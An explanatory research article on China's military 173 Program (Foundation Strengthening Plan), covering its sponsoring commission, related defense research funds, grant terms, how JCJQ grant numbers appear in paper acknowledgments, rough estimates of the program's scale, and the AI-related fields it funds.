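# The 173 Program: the Chinese military's Foundation Strengthening Plan for basic research

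## The commission, the program and the other defense research funds

The 173 Program is a Chinese military program that funds basic research at universities and research institutes. Its longer name is the Foundation Strengthening Plan (基础加强计划), sometimes translated as the Basic Strengthening Plan. The Science and Technology Commission of the Central Military Commission (CMC) reportedly runs it. The CMC, which Xi Jinping chairs, commands China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA). Its Science and Technology Commission ("the commission") deals with research whose military use may be years away.

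The best public evidence that the commission runs the 173 Program is second-hand. It is an entry in *各类科技项目信息指南*, an undated guide to research grants on the website of Nanchang Hangkong University. According to the guide, the commission set up a "rapid response group" for defense innovation under the 173 Program. The guide also describes one part of the program, the Technical Field Fund (技术领域基金), in some detail. It does not explicitly state that the commission runs the whole program. That is an inference, though a fairly safe one, since a university research office has every reason to get a grant's sponsor right. The guide refers to the program only by the number 173. The longer name comes from the acknowledgments of scientific papers, where researchers name their funders.

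The public record is thin largely because of secrecy. The guide describes one call for proposals with 403 research directions, only 19 of which were in the part marked public. The rest were in lists labeled A and B. The guide doesn't explain these labels, but they probably mean restricted circulation. Several other military schemes advertise on the armed forces' procurement website, but the guide gives no website for the 173 Program. The university's research office passes the program's calls on to staff.

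The program's funding is also hard to trace. Tai Ming Cheung, a specialist on Chinese defense technology at the University of California San Diego, testified to a US congressional advisory body that the Chinese government publishes no budget for defense research and development, and that most of this spending falls outside the official defense budget (Cheung 2023, *Priorities, Policies, and Budgets for China's Defense Modernization*). He could only estimate it by subtraction. For 2011, two academics had found that the 71 central agencies they examined accounted for 44 percent of the central government's science spending. Eight security-related bodies disclosed nothing, so they presumably spent the other 56 percent, around 110 billion yuan ($17 billion), but that total doesn't show how much went to any single grant program.

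English names add another difficulty. In *Are Research Security Policies in the US Working?*, Stoff, Sava and Eads (2026) traced Chinese defense laboratories through their joint papers with American institutions. Most of these laboratories leave "defense" out of their official English names. The Foundation Strengthening Plan has no military word in its name even in Chinese.

### Where the commission came from

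The commission grew out of an older science and technology committee. In 1998 the CMC created the General Armament Department to manage the PLA's weapons, and the department took over the committee from an earlier agency that had answered to both the military and the civilian government. The committee's first director under the department was Zhu Guangya, who had helped lead China's nuclear weapons work.

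At the end of 2015 Xi reorganized the high command. The General Armament Department became the CMC's Equipment Development Department, and the old department's science committee became a higher-ranking commission that reported directly to the CMC (Cheung 2019, *Keeping Up with the Jundui*). The commission formally dates from January 2016. Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, a physicist who worked on particle accelerators and high-power microwaves, had led the committee since 2014 and stayed on as head of the commission.

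The people and expertise carried over, but the commission was now further removed from the officers who buy weapons. Cheung read the promotion as a sign that Xi was serious about original research and wanted a high-level body to coordinate it, though he called these early thoughts speculative. Xi also had a motive, according to Cheung's chapter. China's defense industry had long advanced by absorbing foreign technology, but Xi had concluded that foreign countries would no longer sell the core technologies China wanted.

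According to China's 2019 defense white paper, the commission manages strategy for defense science and technology, organizes work at the technological frontier and promotes military-civil fusion, the policy of drawing civilian companies and universities into defense work. Cheung told the congressional body that the Equipment Development Department is the military's main organization for developing, testing and procuring armaments. Roughly, the commission looks for technologies that might matter and the department turns them into equipment. The two also cooperate on adapting new technology for military use, and no public document defines exactly how their responsibilities are divided.

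Cheung notes that observers have compared the commission to DARPA, the Pentagon agency that backs high-risk technology. The comparison fits the commission's general remit but fits the Technical Field Fund less well. The fund mainly supports exploratory work by younger researchers, so it looks more like the ordinary basic-research offices of the US Air Force or Navy.

The military commission is easily confused with the Central Science and Technology Commission, a civilian body that the Communist Party set up in 2023 to direct science policy for the whole country. Cheung (2025), in *China's Competitive Model for Strategic Science, Technology, and Innovation Development*, treats the party commission's creation as a return to the centralized party leadership of the Cold War. The abbreviation CSTC does not distinguish the two, since Cheung uses it for the military body in his earlier work and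 for the party body in the 2025 work.

### What "basic" means here

According to the guide, the Technical Field Fund aims to strengthen basic innovative research by exploring new principles, concepts, methods and technologies. Including new technologies is a little odd, because the usual statistical definition of basic research is work that seeks knowledge with no particular application in view, and a new technology is an application or close to one.

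The guide's fifteen main fields leave little room for research with no application in view. One is "basic disciplines". The others are technologies, such as advanced materials, energy and electronic components, or plainly military problems, such as detecting targets and describing how targets and their surroundings appear to sensors.

Chinese science officials call this kind of work "strategy-oriented" basic research. *国家战略导向的基础研究计划专家体系建设运行思考* (Ye 叶, 2025), an article on how to organize expert panels for state research programs, defines the term as research with explicit national goals, tied to economic development and national security, that needs large and steady funding over a long period. Ye writes that the government organizes this research and that it reflects the will of the state. Ye does not discuss the 173 Program, so applying the definition here is an inference, but it fits the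 program closely.

The State Administration of Science, Technology and Industry for National Defense (SASTIND), a civilian agency that oversees the defense industry, also gives its own research grants. Its published call for projects, *Guidelines for Basic Research and Cutting-Edge Technology Projects* (2018), lists topics such as how mechanical, electrical and magnetic effects interact in electromagnetic launch, which uses magnetic force instead of steam or explosives to propel an aircraft or projectile. Another topic is how animals' bodies cushion impacts, for use in impact-resistant technology. The launch topic belongs to a class of projects from which SASTIND wanted "basic theories, basic methods, and key mechanisms". Its larger projects were to produce prototypes, software or technical standards.

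For the launch topic, "basic" describes what the researcher delivers, but the purpose is military from the start. In these programs, the word does not mean that the research is of no particular use to the sponsor. The military purpose doesn't make the science worse, or even secret. Someone who works out how coupled magnetic and mechanical loads behave has learned something general, and may well publish it in an ordinary journal.

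The guide says the rapid response group takes applications all year and looks for "rapid commercial solutions" to needs that the military has published, which is close to the opposite of exploratory research. Either the 173 Program has a fast, applied arm beside the Technical Field Fund, or the guide ran together descriptions of two different schemes. The entry is too short to tell which.

### The number

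The name follows the pattern of China's two best-known civilian research programs, the 863 Program for high technology and the 973 Program for basic research. Their digits stand for a year and a month, March 1986 and March 1997. The years match the list of Chinese technology programs in NBR (2024), from the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute. On the same pattern, 173 means March 2017.

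That date is an inference, because the guide gives neither a start date nor an explanation of the number, and no official account of the name is known. It is plausible, since the commission would have been fourteen months old, long enough to design a program. But March 2017 could equally be the date of a decision, an approval or a first call, and the pattern doesn't show which.

The echo of 973 in particular may be deliberate, since a military program for basic research with a number ending in 73 looks like a counterpart to the civilian one, but nobody in a position to know has publicly confirmed this. The 973 Program already had a security purpose. The Ministry of Science and Technology wrote in its 2012 notice *关于发布国家重点基础研究发展计划和重大科学研究计划2013年项目申报指南的通知* that the program's main task was to solve key scientific problems in economic construction, social development and national security. Both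 civilian programs have since merged into the National Key R&D Program.

### The neighboring funds

A Chinese engineer with an idea of military interest can apply to several funds, and their descriptions overlap enough to mislead outsiders.

SASTIND's defense basic research program is the easiest to confuse with the 173 Program. Its aim in the Nanchang guide is research with new ideas, concepts, principles and methods, which is almost the wording used for the Technical Field Fund. The Chinese title of SASTIND's 2018 call, *国防科技工业强基工程基础研究与前沿技术项目指南*, contains 强基工程 ("strengthening-the-foundations project"), which shares two characters with 基础加强计划, the 173 Program's Chinese name. The programs differ in their sponsors and in whom the research serves. SASTIND is a civilian agency under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, and its program serves the industry that designs and builds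 weapons, while the commission is part of the military. Private companies that lead a SASTIND project must bring in a partner that could use the result in defense production.

SASTIND officials evidently knew about the overlap. In the 2018 call, they told applicants to coordinate with civilian and military research plans and to apply through a single channel, so that the state would not pay twice for the same work. The instruction does not mention the 173 Program, but it would cover military plans of that sort.

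Equipment pre-research comes later in a technology's development. According to the guide, its shared-technology branch pays for engineering work at technology readiness levels 4 to 6. On the nine-level scale, level 4 means that components work together in a laboratory, and level 6 means that a prototype works in realistic conditions. The individual services also fund pre-research. The military's procurement website, 全军武器装备采购信息网, carried the navy's call *海军发布2017年装备预研创新项目指南* (2017), which had 31 public topics and 38 classified ones. One public topic was an aircraft engine coating that would withstand heat and corrosion and make the engine harder to detect by radar and infrared.

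Nearly half of the navy's topics were public, compared with fewer than one in twenty in the 173 call in the guide. This is surprising because the 173 Program supposedly funds more fundamental research. Two calls from different sponsors prove little, but they count against the assumption that basic research is the most open part of Chinese military science.

The Huiyan scheme (慧眼行动, roughly "Operation Discerning Eye") looks for existing inventions that have passed a first feasibility test and could move quickly into military equipment. Its organizers search local universities, institutes of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, private firms and other organizations outside the usual military suppliers. The Technical Field Fund pays for the earlier research that seeks such results.

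The guide also lists a "rapid support" (快速支持) program, which resembles the Technical Field Fund more than Huiyan does. It funds unusual and risky ideas, mostly from younger scientists, and can follow a short first grant with a larger one. Its calls appear on the procurement website. From a project summary alone, an outsider might struggle to tell whether rapid support or the Technical Field Fund had paid for the work.

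The National Natural Science Foundation of China (NSFC) is the main civilian funder of basic research, and many of its grants let scientists propose their own questions. But it also runs the NSAF Joint Fund with the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's nuclear weapons developer. *Twenty Years of the NSAF Joint Fund*, by Wang, Li and colleagues, describes the fund's work as "requirement-led" basic research. An NSFC grant therefore does not by itself rule out a military sponsor, while a 173 Program grant points directly to one.

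### The fall of two directors

Liu Guozhi led the commission until 2021. His successor was Zhao Xiaozhe, a vice admiral and specialist in command-and-control systems who had been its deputy director since 2018. If the program does date from 2017, Liu and Zhao headed the commission for most or all of the program's existence.

Caixin, in *中国工程院撤下军委科技委原主任、海军中将赵晓哲院士简历* (2026), reported on August 18 that the Chinese Academy of Engineering had removed Zhao's name and biography from its list of members, and that Liu's name was also gone from the Chinese Academy of Sciences' list. On October 29 the Communist Party's Central Committee confirmed Zhao's expulsion. The Taiwanese news site 蕃新聞, in *33人遭開除黨籍軍方占16人 解放軍報喊從嚴治黨* (2026), listed him among 16 military figures in the same announcement. It gave his former post as deputy director, but Caixin's more specific account names him as Liu's successor as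 director.

Liu was not on that list, but this means little because the list covered full and alternate members of the current Central Committee, and Liu had belonged to the previous one.

The most senior person named was Zhang Youxia, a former CMC vice chairman who had been ousted earlier and who was the first head of the Equipment Development Department after the 2015 reorganization. Radio Free Asia's *五中全会公布处分大批军工领导* (2026) counted four leaders from the nuclear, space and other defense industries among those punished, and quoted scholars who thought most of the fallen defense-industry leaders probably had ties to Zhang. The scholars' view is outside analysis and does not establish why Zhao fell.

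Caixin did not name a successor to Zhao, and it is unclear who leads the commission now. None of these reports mentions the 173 Program. A change of leadership could delay calls for proposals or shift their topics, but there is no public evidence so far that it has done either.

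## How grants are offered to universities and institutes

Nearly everything public about the terms of a 173 grant comes from one short entry in the funding guide that Nanchang Hangkong University posted for its staff in May 2022. The entry refers to "this call" (本次指南) without giving the year, so the research office probably copied the text from a notice that was current at the time.

The call had 295 class A and 89 class B research directions, in addition to the 19 open ones. Key projects received 2 to 3 million yuan (roughly $300,000 to $450,000 at 2022 exchange rates) and general projects up to 1 million. Both kinds were limited to three years. Project leaders were to be mainly researchers under 45, but the guide doesn't explain who could be an exception.

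Class A covered 28 fields and class B covered 14, and some fields may appear in both. The guide lists only fifteen "main" fields, so at least thirteen class A fields have not been publicly named.

### How reliable the guide is

The guide's figures for the 173 Program are probably right for that one call, though no other public document confirms them and they may not hold for calls in other years. A figure as specific as 295 directions in 28 fields is unlikely to be a guess, and the office had no reason to alter what it copied. The guide does contain errors. Its numbered entries run from 1 to 9 and then go back to 3, and one program's name changes slightly halfway through its entry.

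The guide is probably wrong to treat the "rapid response group" as part of the 173 Program. Its 173 entry begins with this group, before the Technical Field Fund, but *Rapid Innovation with Chinese Characteristics* (De La Bruyère, 2021) describes the group as a separate operation. The commission set up the first team in Shenzhen in 2018, and teams in Chongqing and Dalian followed. They look for commercial technology with military uses and usually want delivery within 6 to 12 months. De La Bruyère counted at least 57 of their requests, nine of them for aerial drones, and compared the teams to the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit, which buys from commercial firms.

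Marcus Clay, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute, also places the group elsewhere in *The PLA's New Push for Military Technology Innovation* (The Diplomat, 2020). Clay writes that the group manages the National Defense Science and Technology Special Innovation Zone, a funding program of the commission, with staff from the CMC and the Shenzhen government. The article does not mention the 173 Program.

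The guide most likely conflates two activities of the same commission. They may still be linked administratively, because the guide puts "173 Program" in front of the group's name and the two may share a budget. But the year-round applications and commercial solutions probably have nothing to do with the Technical Field Fund. A call with a fixed list of directions would normally have a closing date, though the guide doesn't give one.

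### Who chooses the topics

No public source describes how the commission drafts the 173 Program's research directions, but a flow chart from Beijing Institute of Technology shows how SASTIND, a related agency, prepares its calls. SASTIND first asks for suggestions, which the university's research office collects from its academics and sends in. SASTIND then assesses what the call should contain and issues it. An academic can therefore help to shape a call and later apply under it. The commission may do something similar, but this is a guess based on SASTIND's practice.

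The commission takes ideas from outside. In September 2020 it held its first open day for defense innovation in Beijing. The Diplomat reported that it had accepted 755 ideas from the public, online and by mail, before the event. Representatives of 44 universities, institutes and companies (or possibly 44 people from fewer organizations) met the commission's leaders, who told the relevant offices to follow up. It is unknown whether any of the ideas became a 173 topic.

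A biography on AMiner, a website that compiles profiles of academics, describes a materials scientist at Beijing Institute of Technology as the "technical chief" of a 173 project and as deputy head of a commission expert group on "major priority directions". At least one scientist has therefore both advised the commission on priorities and received its funding. The profile doesn't show whether he held both roles at once or helped draft the topic of his own project.

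### How a call reaches researchers

The guide lists the research office as the only way for staff to find a 173 call. For the other military and defense-industry schemes, it says staff can also look up the calls themselves. This small difference may be accidental, but it fits a program that makes little information public, where researchers learn of a topic because the office decides to pass it on.

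The meaning of classes A and B is uncertain, but the guide explains the same letters for SASTIND's civil space research program. In that program, class A projects are classified, and staff must go to the office to read about them. Class B projects are open, and SASTIND publishes them on its website.

That explanation can't be applied directly to the 173 call, which already has an open class, so its class B must be something else. Most likely, A and B are both restricted and differ in how secret they are or in who may see them. They could instead differ in who may apply, for example with one list for military institutes and another for universities. No public information shows which reading is correct. Either way, an academic without the right access would have had 19 topics to choose from.

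CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, translated SASTIND's 2018 open call as *Project to Strengthen Development of the Defense Technology Industry*. The translators called it unusual among public documents because it gives specifics about the technologies the military wants. No 173 call of that kind is public, so the subjects of the 19 open directions are not publicly known.

### Applying

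The guide does not describe the 173 application itself. Under the SASTIND procedure at Beijing Institute of Technology, the researcher writes a proposal, the finance department checks the budget, and the research office checks the form and officially submits everything, so the university is in effect the applicant. Under SASTIND's 2018 call, private firms and civilian companies outside central government control apply through the defense-industry office of their region, while everyone else applies through the body that supervises them. A university's 173 application probably also goes through its research office, because that office receives the call.

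The rapid support scheme is similar, and its terms are useful for comparison, but it belongs to a different part of the military. According to The Diplomat, it grew out of a directive from the CMC's Equipment Development Department, and its page on the procurement website appeared around April 2020.

| Grant | Money (yuan) | Length | Leader |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Technical Field Fund, general project | up to 1 million | up to 3 years | mainly under 45 |
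| Technical Field Fund, key project | 2–3 million | up to 3 years | mainly under 45 |
| Rapid support, first stage | 200,000–500,000 | 6–12 months | mainly under 40 |
| Rapid support, second stage | 1–2 million | 1–2 years | mainly under 45 |

A scientist who goes through both stages of rapid support gets between 1.2 and 2.5 million yuan over one and a half to three years. That is more than a general project pays, and the upper end overlaps with the funding for a key project. Under rapid support, the department can spend as little as 200,000 yuan to test whether a principle works, then stop. The guide includes no such early exit for the Technical Field Fund, so the commission may be taking a larger risk on each idea at the start. A more developed project can also go straight to the second stage of rapid support.

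Prestige may matter to applicants as much as money. Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics' *2018年职称评定/岗位评聘国家级项目认定目录* (2018) lists the grants that count as national-level when the university decides on promotions. Any commission project that the university leads counts, whatever its size, but a SASTIND project counts only if it is worth at least 2 million yuan. Under those rules, a general project from the Technical Field Fund would have helped a young lecturer's promotion, while a SASTIND grant of the same size would not. This is one university's policy in one year, but it gives academics in their thirties a reason to want a fairly small military grant.

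### Review and award

It is not publicly known who reviews 173 Program proposals for the commission, what criteria they use or what share of applicants succeed. At SASTIND, an evaluation body reviews the proposals and the agency makes the final choice. The winners then write a "task book" setting out what they will do, which goes through a further review before the work is settled.

The guide also doesn't give the number of projects the commission would support in each direction, though other military schemes do. Zhejiang Gongshang University's *2022年度共用信息系统装备预研（基础类项目）指南清单（公开项目）* (2022), a 47-page list of open equipment pre-research topics, gives each topic's secrecy level, budget limit, number of awards and length in months. One topic, an eye-tracking control for soldiers fighting in cities, offers up to 2 million yuan to a single winner for 24 months and requires the device to respond correctly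 at least 90 percent of the time. Topics posted by Northwest University (2018) show that a smaller grant scheme planned five projects of up to 500,000 yuan each on simulating equipment that combines software with physical machinery. Because the number of awards per topic varies this much, the number of grants can't be worked out from the 403 directions.

Award notices that name the 173 Program are hard to find, and none from 2023 to 2026 has been found. Some may be posted on university websites that outsiders rarely check. The funding that can be found is credited to the commission, with no program named.

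Staff pages at China University of Mining and Technology contain several examples. The university approved the most recent, an applied research project, on December 1, 2025, and it was due to finish on November 30, 2026. Asterisks replace its title. Another applied project began in November 2022 and was due to end in December 2024. The title of a basic research project from June 2020 shows only the words "intelligent" and "technology", with asterisks between them. The university files all three under "GF", evidently short for *guofang* (national defense).

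Any of these could be a 173 grant, but the sponsor's name isn't enough to show it. The commission also sponsored a fourth project at the university, which started in August 2021, but a note on the page assigns it to the Special Innovation Zone. The university classes that project as basic research, so the word "basic" doesn't identify the 173 Program either. The one-year project of December 2025 looks more like the rapid response teams' work because it is short and labeled applied, though the Technical Field Fund has no minimum length that would exclude it.

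All these records come from universities. Research institutes, such as those of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, may receive 173 funding on the same terms, but no call or award notice from an institute is available to confirm this.

### After the award

It is also unclear how finished 173 projects are checked. SASTIND requires annual plans and reports, then a financial audit, then tests of the results against agreed targets before it formally accepts the work. Rapid support involves fewer checks. According to the guide, the sponsor does not examine prices or hold mid-term checks, and it reviews spending and results together at the end. The guide presents this as a special feature, which suggests that mid-term checks are normal in military grants. The 173 Program may well have them, but its entry doesn't mention any.

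Pages at China University of Mining and Technology show what happened when two commission projects came due. The Special Innovation Zone project was due in June 2023, and the university recorded its completion in January 2024. The other was due in December 2024. In December 2025 the university registered a "leftover funds" project (结余项目) under the same number with a "Y" added, to run until August 2027. Apparently the researcher could keep unspent money and use it for further work. Because the page names the commission as sponsor and gives the follow-on its own number, anyone counting awards from such pages could easily count the same money twice.

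### Larger projects

The 173 Program may also pay for bigger projects outside the Technical Field Fund. The strongest hint is the title "technical chief" in the AMiner biography. The guide mentions no such post for the fund, and a project of at most 3 million yuan would hardly need one. The title would make more sense in a large project where one scientist is responsible for the technical work of several teams. This is an inference from the job title, since the profile doesn't give the project's budget or the number of teams.

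The commission splits some of its projects among several teams. A researcher's page at Xi'an Jiaotong University lists a sub-project (子课题) of a commission project. The sub-project was worth 300,000 yuan and ran from January 2018 to December 2021. That is longer than the Technical Field Fund allowed in the call described in the guide, so the grant was either of a different kind or made under earlier rules. The page doesn't mention the 173 Program or give the size of the parent project.

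## What papers and grant numbers show of the program's scale

No official budget or grant count for the 173 Program is publicly known. The civilian 973 Program was far more open. According to the Ministry of Science and Technology's *国家科技计划2011年度报告* (2011), the 973 Program started 497 projects and cost 11.5 billion yuan between 2006 and 2010.

The official defense budget doesn't show the program's size either, because most spending on defense research falls outside it, as Cheung testified. The budget might include the commission's grants, since the commission belongs to the military, but public sources don't establish whether it does.

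Many journals ask scientists to name their funders, and that acknowledgment at the end of a paper is often the only public record of a 173 grant.

### From acknowledgments to a list of grants

The program has no standard English name, so finding its papers requires searching under several names. A search for "Foundation Strengthening Plan" would miss all three of the following papers. *Effects of audiovisual interactions on working memory* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2023) credits the "Military Science and Technology Commission Basic Strengthening Plan Project". *Alteration of N6-Methyladenosine mRNA Methylation in a Human Stem Cell-Derived Cardiomyocyte Model* uses "Basic Research Reinforcement Project". *Shared and Unshared Feature Extraction in Major Depression During Music Listening* uses only "National Foundation in China", which people are unlikely to search for.

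The grant number is a better guide because authors copy it instead of translating it. All three papers give a number containing JCJQ, which matches the initials of *jichu jiaqiang*, "foundation strengthening". Searching for those letters can turn up names missing from the original list.

Web of Science, a large index of scientific papers, stores the full text of each acknowledgment and extracts the funders' names and grant numbers into two separate fields, as *Characterization, description, and considerations for the use of funding acknowledgement data* (2016) explains. Searching the full text is safer because the extraction can fail.

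The next step is to record each paper's institution and subject, then remove duplicates. *Funding Data from Publication Acknowledgements* (2016) reproduces a cancer paper that lists two Czech funders with their grant numbers under "Funding", then names them again without the numbers under "Acknowledgments", so a careless count would include each funder twice. One grant can also produce several papers, and several teams can share one project. Counting projects therefore requires merging grant numbers that differ only in their last part, while counting recipients requires keeping them separate.

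### How to read a JCJQ number

The working-memory paper is a good example because its funding statement names the commission. Most of the authors' institutions are military, led by the Fourth Military Medical University in Xi'an. The researchers asked 60 male undergraduates whether a number on a screen matched the one shown two or three steps earlier. In the harder version, accuracy fell from 89 to 83 percent when the students also had to respond to one tone and ignore another. The researchers could not tell whether the students did worse because they were combining two senses or just doing two tasks. The results would interest cockpit designers, but the experiment is ordinary psychology.

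The grant number is 2020-JCJQ-ZD-263-04. The paper came out in 2023, so 2020 is probably the year of the call or the award. ZD probably stands for *zhongdian* (重点), "key", and the JJ in the other two numbers for *jijin* (基金), "fund". The Nanchang guide's entry on the 173 Program uses both words, in "key projects" (重点项目) and the Technical Field Fund (技术领域基金). But no public document explains the code, and ZD could equally stand for *zhongda* (重大), "major".

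According to the guide, the Technical Field Fund has key projects of its own, so ZD could mark those and JJ the fund's general projects. Or JJ could mark every grant from the fund, and ZD larger projects elsewhere in the program. The second explanation seems more likely, though three numbers are not enough to decide. The "04" at the end of the ZD number looks like the fourth part of project 263, and a project with at least four parts would be hard to fit within the fund's limit of 3 million yuan.

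The letters ZD in a grant number are not enough to identify the program. *Risk for Cardiovascular Death Associated With Waist Circumference and Diabetes* attributes grant 19-163-15-ZD-009-001-10 to the commission's Special Innovation Zone, a separate program. The commission may use the same abbreviation in both.

JCKY numbers look like JCJQ numbers but belong to a different program. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Target Coordinated Search Algorithm for Swarm Robotics Considering Practical Constraints*, credit grant JCKY2019403D006 to the "National Defense Basic Research Program of China". That is almost certainly SASTIND's program, though the paper doesn't name the agency. JCKY would fit *jichu keyan* (基础科研), "basic scientific research". This program also has more than one English name. *In-orbit Test of the Weak Equivalence Principle with Atom Interferometry* (2026), which reports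 a physics experiment in space, credits a JCKY grant to the "Defense Industrial Technology Development Program".

The same team can have both kinds of grant. The paper on depression and music lists JCKY2019110B009 and 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252 together, without distinguishing their funders. The two grants may have covered different parts of the work or supported different authors, so this doesn't show that the state paid twice for the same work.

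None of the three funding statements with JCJQ numbers uses the number 173, so the link between these grants and the program in the Nanchang guide is an inference from the shared sponsor and matching terms. The inference is strong for the working-memory paper, which names the commission, and weaker for the other two, where the sponsor has to be inferred from the letters JCJQ.

### The grants found so far

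A limited search of PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, found only these three JCJQ numbers. A search of arXiv, where physicists, mathematicians and computer scientists post papers, found none. Neither search could match an exact string of characters, so there are probably many more such numbers.

| Grant number | Subject | Institution |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2020-JCJQ-ZD-263-04 | Working memory | Fourth Military Medical University and air force institutions |
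| 2020-JCJQ-JJ-252 | Depression and music listening | Probably Dalian University of Technology |
| 2021-JCJQ-JJ-1079 | Damage to heart cells from a class of cancer drugs | Probably the PLA General Hospital |

The institutions in the last two rows are inferred from the papers' other funding. The depression study also received money from Dalian University of Technology's research funds, and the heart-cell study received a grant from the PLA General Hospital.

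All three papers are about medicine or psychology, but this reflects PubMed Central's coverage more than the 173 Program's focus. Engineers seldom publish in the journals it archives, so a search for AI papers that name the program would have to look elsewhere. Still, the medical papers are a little surprising, because none of the fifteen main fields in the Nanchang guide is medical. Medicine may count as one of the program's "basic disciplines", or it may be among the fields the guide doesn't name. Either way, the program's scope seems wider than the guide's list suggests.

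### What serial numbers could reveal

The serial numbers of a few known grants can sometimes be used to estimate how many grants exist. Statisticians call this the German tank problem, because the Allies estimated German tank production in the Second World War from the serial numbers on captured tanks.

If someone draws *k* different numbers at random from a series that runs from 1 to *N*, the highest will be *k*(*N* + 1)/(*k* + 1) on average. Setting this equal to *m*, the highest number seen, and solving for *N* gives an estimate of *m* + *m*/*k* − 1. The series therefore probably extends past the highest number seen by about the average gap between the numbers drawn.

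For the 173 Program, the answer depends heavily on how the commission numbers its grants:

| Assumed series | Serial numbers seen | Estimated length |
| --- | --- | --- |
| JJ grants, 2020 | 252 | 503 |
| ZD grants, 2020 | 263 | 525 |
| JJ and ZD grants together, 2020 | 252, 263 | about 394 |
| JJ grants, 2021 | 1079 | 2,157 |
| JJ grants, numbered continuously from 2020 to 2021 | 252, 1079 | about 1,618 |

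These estimates are too uncertain to rely on. When only one grant number is available, the formula estimates the total by roughly doubling it. Even if the 2021 series had 21,580 grants, a grant number drawn at random would be 1079 or lower one time in twenty.

If the commission started at 1 in 2021 and skipped no numbers, the number 1079 means it issued at least 1,079 JJ numbers that year. This minimum holds even if the paper wasn't a random draw.

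But the numbering may not be consecutive. The commission may give each field its own block of numbers, in which case 1079 might mean the 79th grant in field 10. The long Special Innovation Zone number has several groups of digits, so at least one of the commission's programs uses a more complicated code than a simple count. The commission may also number applications instead of awards, which would make the program look larger than it is.

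The sample isn't random either, because it contains only work that researchers could publish, in journals that PubMed Central archives. If medical grants are grouped near the end of the series, the estimate will be too high, and if they are grouped near the beginning, it will be too low. More grant numbers would help only if they came from different fields, since a hundred from military hospitals might all fall within the same part of the series.

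### What one call might cost

The call in the Nanchang guide gives a rough idea of cost, assuming the commission made one grant for each of the 403 research directions. The grants would total at most 403 million yuan (about $60 million at 2022 exchange rates) if all were for general projects, and between 806 million and 1.21 billion yuan ($120 million to $180 million) if all were for key projects.

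This is an illustration, because the number of grants per direction is unknown. One grant per direction may be too few, since two of the topics Northwest University posted had three and five planned grants. Three per direction would mean 1,209 grants in the 173 call, and five would mean 2,015. With five, the maximum funding would be about 2 billion yuan if all were general projects and 6 billion if all were key projects. But some directions may attract no proposal good enough to fund.

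The figure of 1,209 grants is close to the serial number 1079, but this may well be a coincidence. The serial number is from 2021, the guide doesn't give the year of its call, and the 1,209 figure is based on a ratio of three grants per direction taken from another scheme.

The money would also be spread over up to three years. If the commission issued a similar call every year, yearly spending would eventually equal about the cost of one call. With one grant per direction, that would be roughly one-sixth to one-half of the 973 Program's average yearly spending from 2006 to 2010, before adjusting for inflation. The 173 Program would then be a substantial source of research money, though a small part of China's total defense research. Any larger projects outside the Technical Field Fund would add to the total.

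### What the papers leave out

The most serious problem with counting papers is that classified work doesn't appear in open journals. Some restricted directions in the guide's call may still lead to open papers, since a secret list can include topics with harmless results, but the research that matters most to the military is the least likely to be published. A paper count will therefore make the program look smaller, more medical and more academic than it is.

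Papers also appear late. The working-memory study came out about three years after the date in its grant number, so grants made in 2025 or 2026 may have produced almost no papers yet. Stoff and colleagues warn of the same delay in their study, which found nearly 1,800 joint papers by American institutions and Chinese defense laboratories. Only 313 of these acknowledged US federal funding. Many of the others may have had no federal funding to disclose, but the gap shows how much smaller a count based on acknowledgments can be than one based on authors' institutions.

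Language is another source of bias. PubMed Central holds mainly English-language papers, and engineers writing for colleagues in China's defense industry may prefer Chinese-language journals. Hospitals and medical schools are likely to be overrepresented because their staff often publish in English.

Even a clear acknowledgment doesn't show how much the program paid. The working-memory paper lists four grants, all from military sources, but doesn't show how much of the cost each one covered. It also doesn't describe the rest of project 263. If the project had several parts, the experiment with the 60 students may be the only one that outsiders can read about.

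## Artificial intelligence and intelligent systems in the program

The most direct evidence that the 173 Program funds artificial intelligence is a field name, military intelligence (军事智能), which the Nanchang guide lists first among the call's fifteen main fields. The term means AI for military use, since Chinese has a different word, 情报, for intelligence in the sense of gathering secrets. Four other fields could also involve AI or the computers and networks it runs on: target detection, advanced computing and software, advanced simulation and assessment, and network information.

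The guide lists military intelligence first but doesn't explain the order, so the position may or may not reflect a priority. It also doesn't divide the money or the research directions by field. If the 295 class A directions were spread evenly over the 28 class A fields, military intelligence would have ten or eleven. With one grant per direction, the field would receive at most about 11 million yuan if all were general projects and 32 million if all were key projects ($1.6 million and $4.7 million at 2022 exchange rates). An even spread is unlikely, though, and the field may have more directions in class B.

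### What the field names probably cover

The guide lists the fields but does not define them. The best available indication of what they cover is a 2018 list of topics, grouped under similar headings, from a different program called equipment pre-research.

Target detection presumably means finding and identifying objects with cameras, radar and other sensors. AI is now a standard tool for this, but much of the work is physics. Under "detection and identification", the 2018 list has topics on materials that scatter less laser light, which make equipment harder to detect. Simulation and assessment also mixes AI with physics. The closest 2018 heading includes software that learns how to fight and a method for predicting when a ship's propeller will hum.

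Advanced computing and software could range from processor design to operating systems. Network information probably covers how military systems exchange data. One 2018 topic of that kind was to develop a radio network that could link more than 64 points in a drone swarm and reorganize itself in under a minute. Such a network does not necessarily require AI.

The fields also overlap. In the 2018 list, one topic on battlefield perception appears under four headings: detection, computing, simulation and electronics. If the 173 Program sorts its directions similarly, counting only the military intelligence field would miss some AI research, and counting all five fields would include much that isn't AI.

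### The missing papers

Thirteen searches for AI papers that credit the program or carry a JCJQ number found none. This is weak evidence that few exist, because the searches could not match exact grant numbers. Among the papers already known, the closest to AI is the psychiatric study of depression and music listening, whose title mentions feature extraction, a routine step in machine learning.

Papers that credit other military funds are easier to find, and one of those funds has a name easily confused with that of a 173 Program fund. *深度学习下的计算成像* (Zuo, Feng and colleagues, 2020), a review of deep learning for imaging, credits a "field fund" (领域基金) grant. The name of the 173 Program's Technical Field Fund (技术领域基金) ends with the same four characters, but the grant in the review belongs to the military's weapons-buying side, which also runs equipment pre-research. The review attributes the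 grant to the General Armament Department, even though it is from the five-year plan that began in 2016, after the department had been reorganized.

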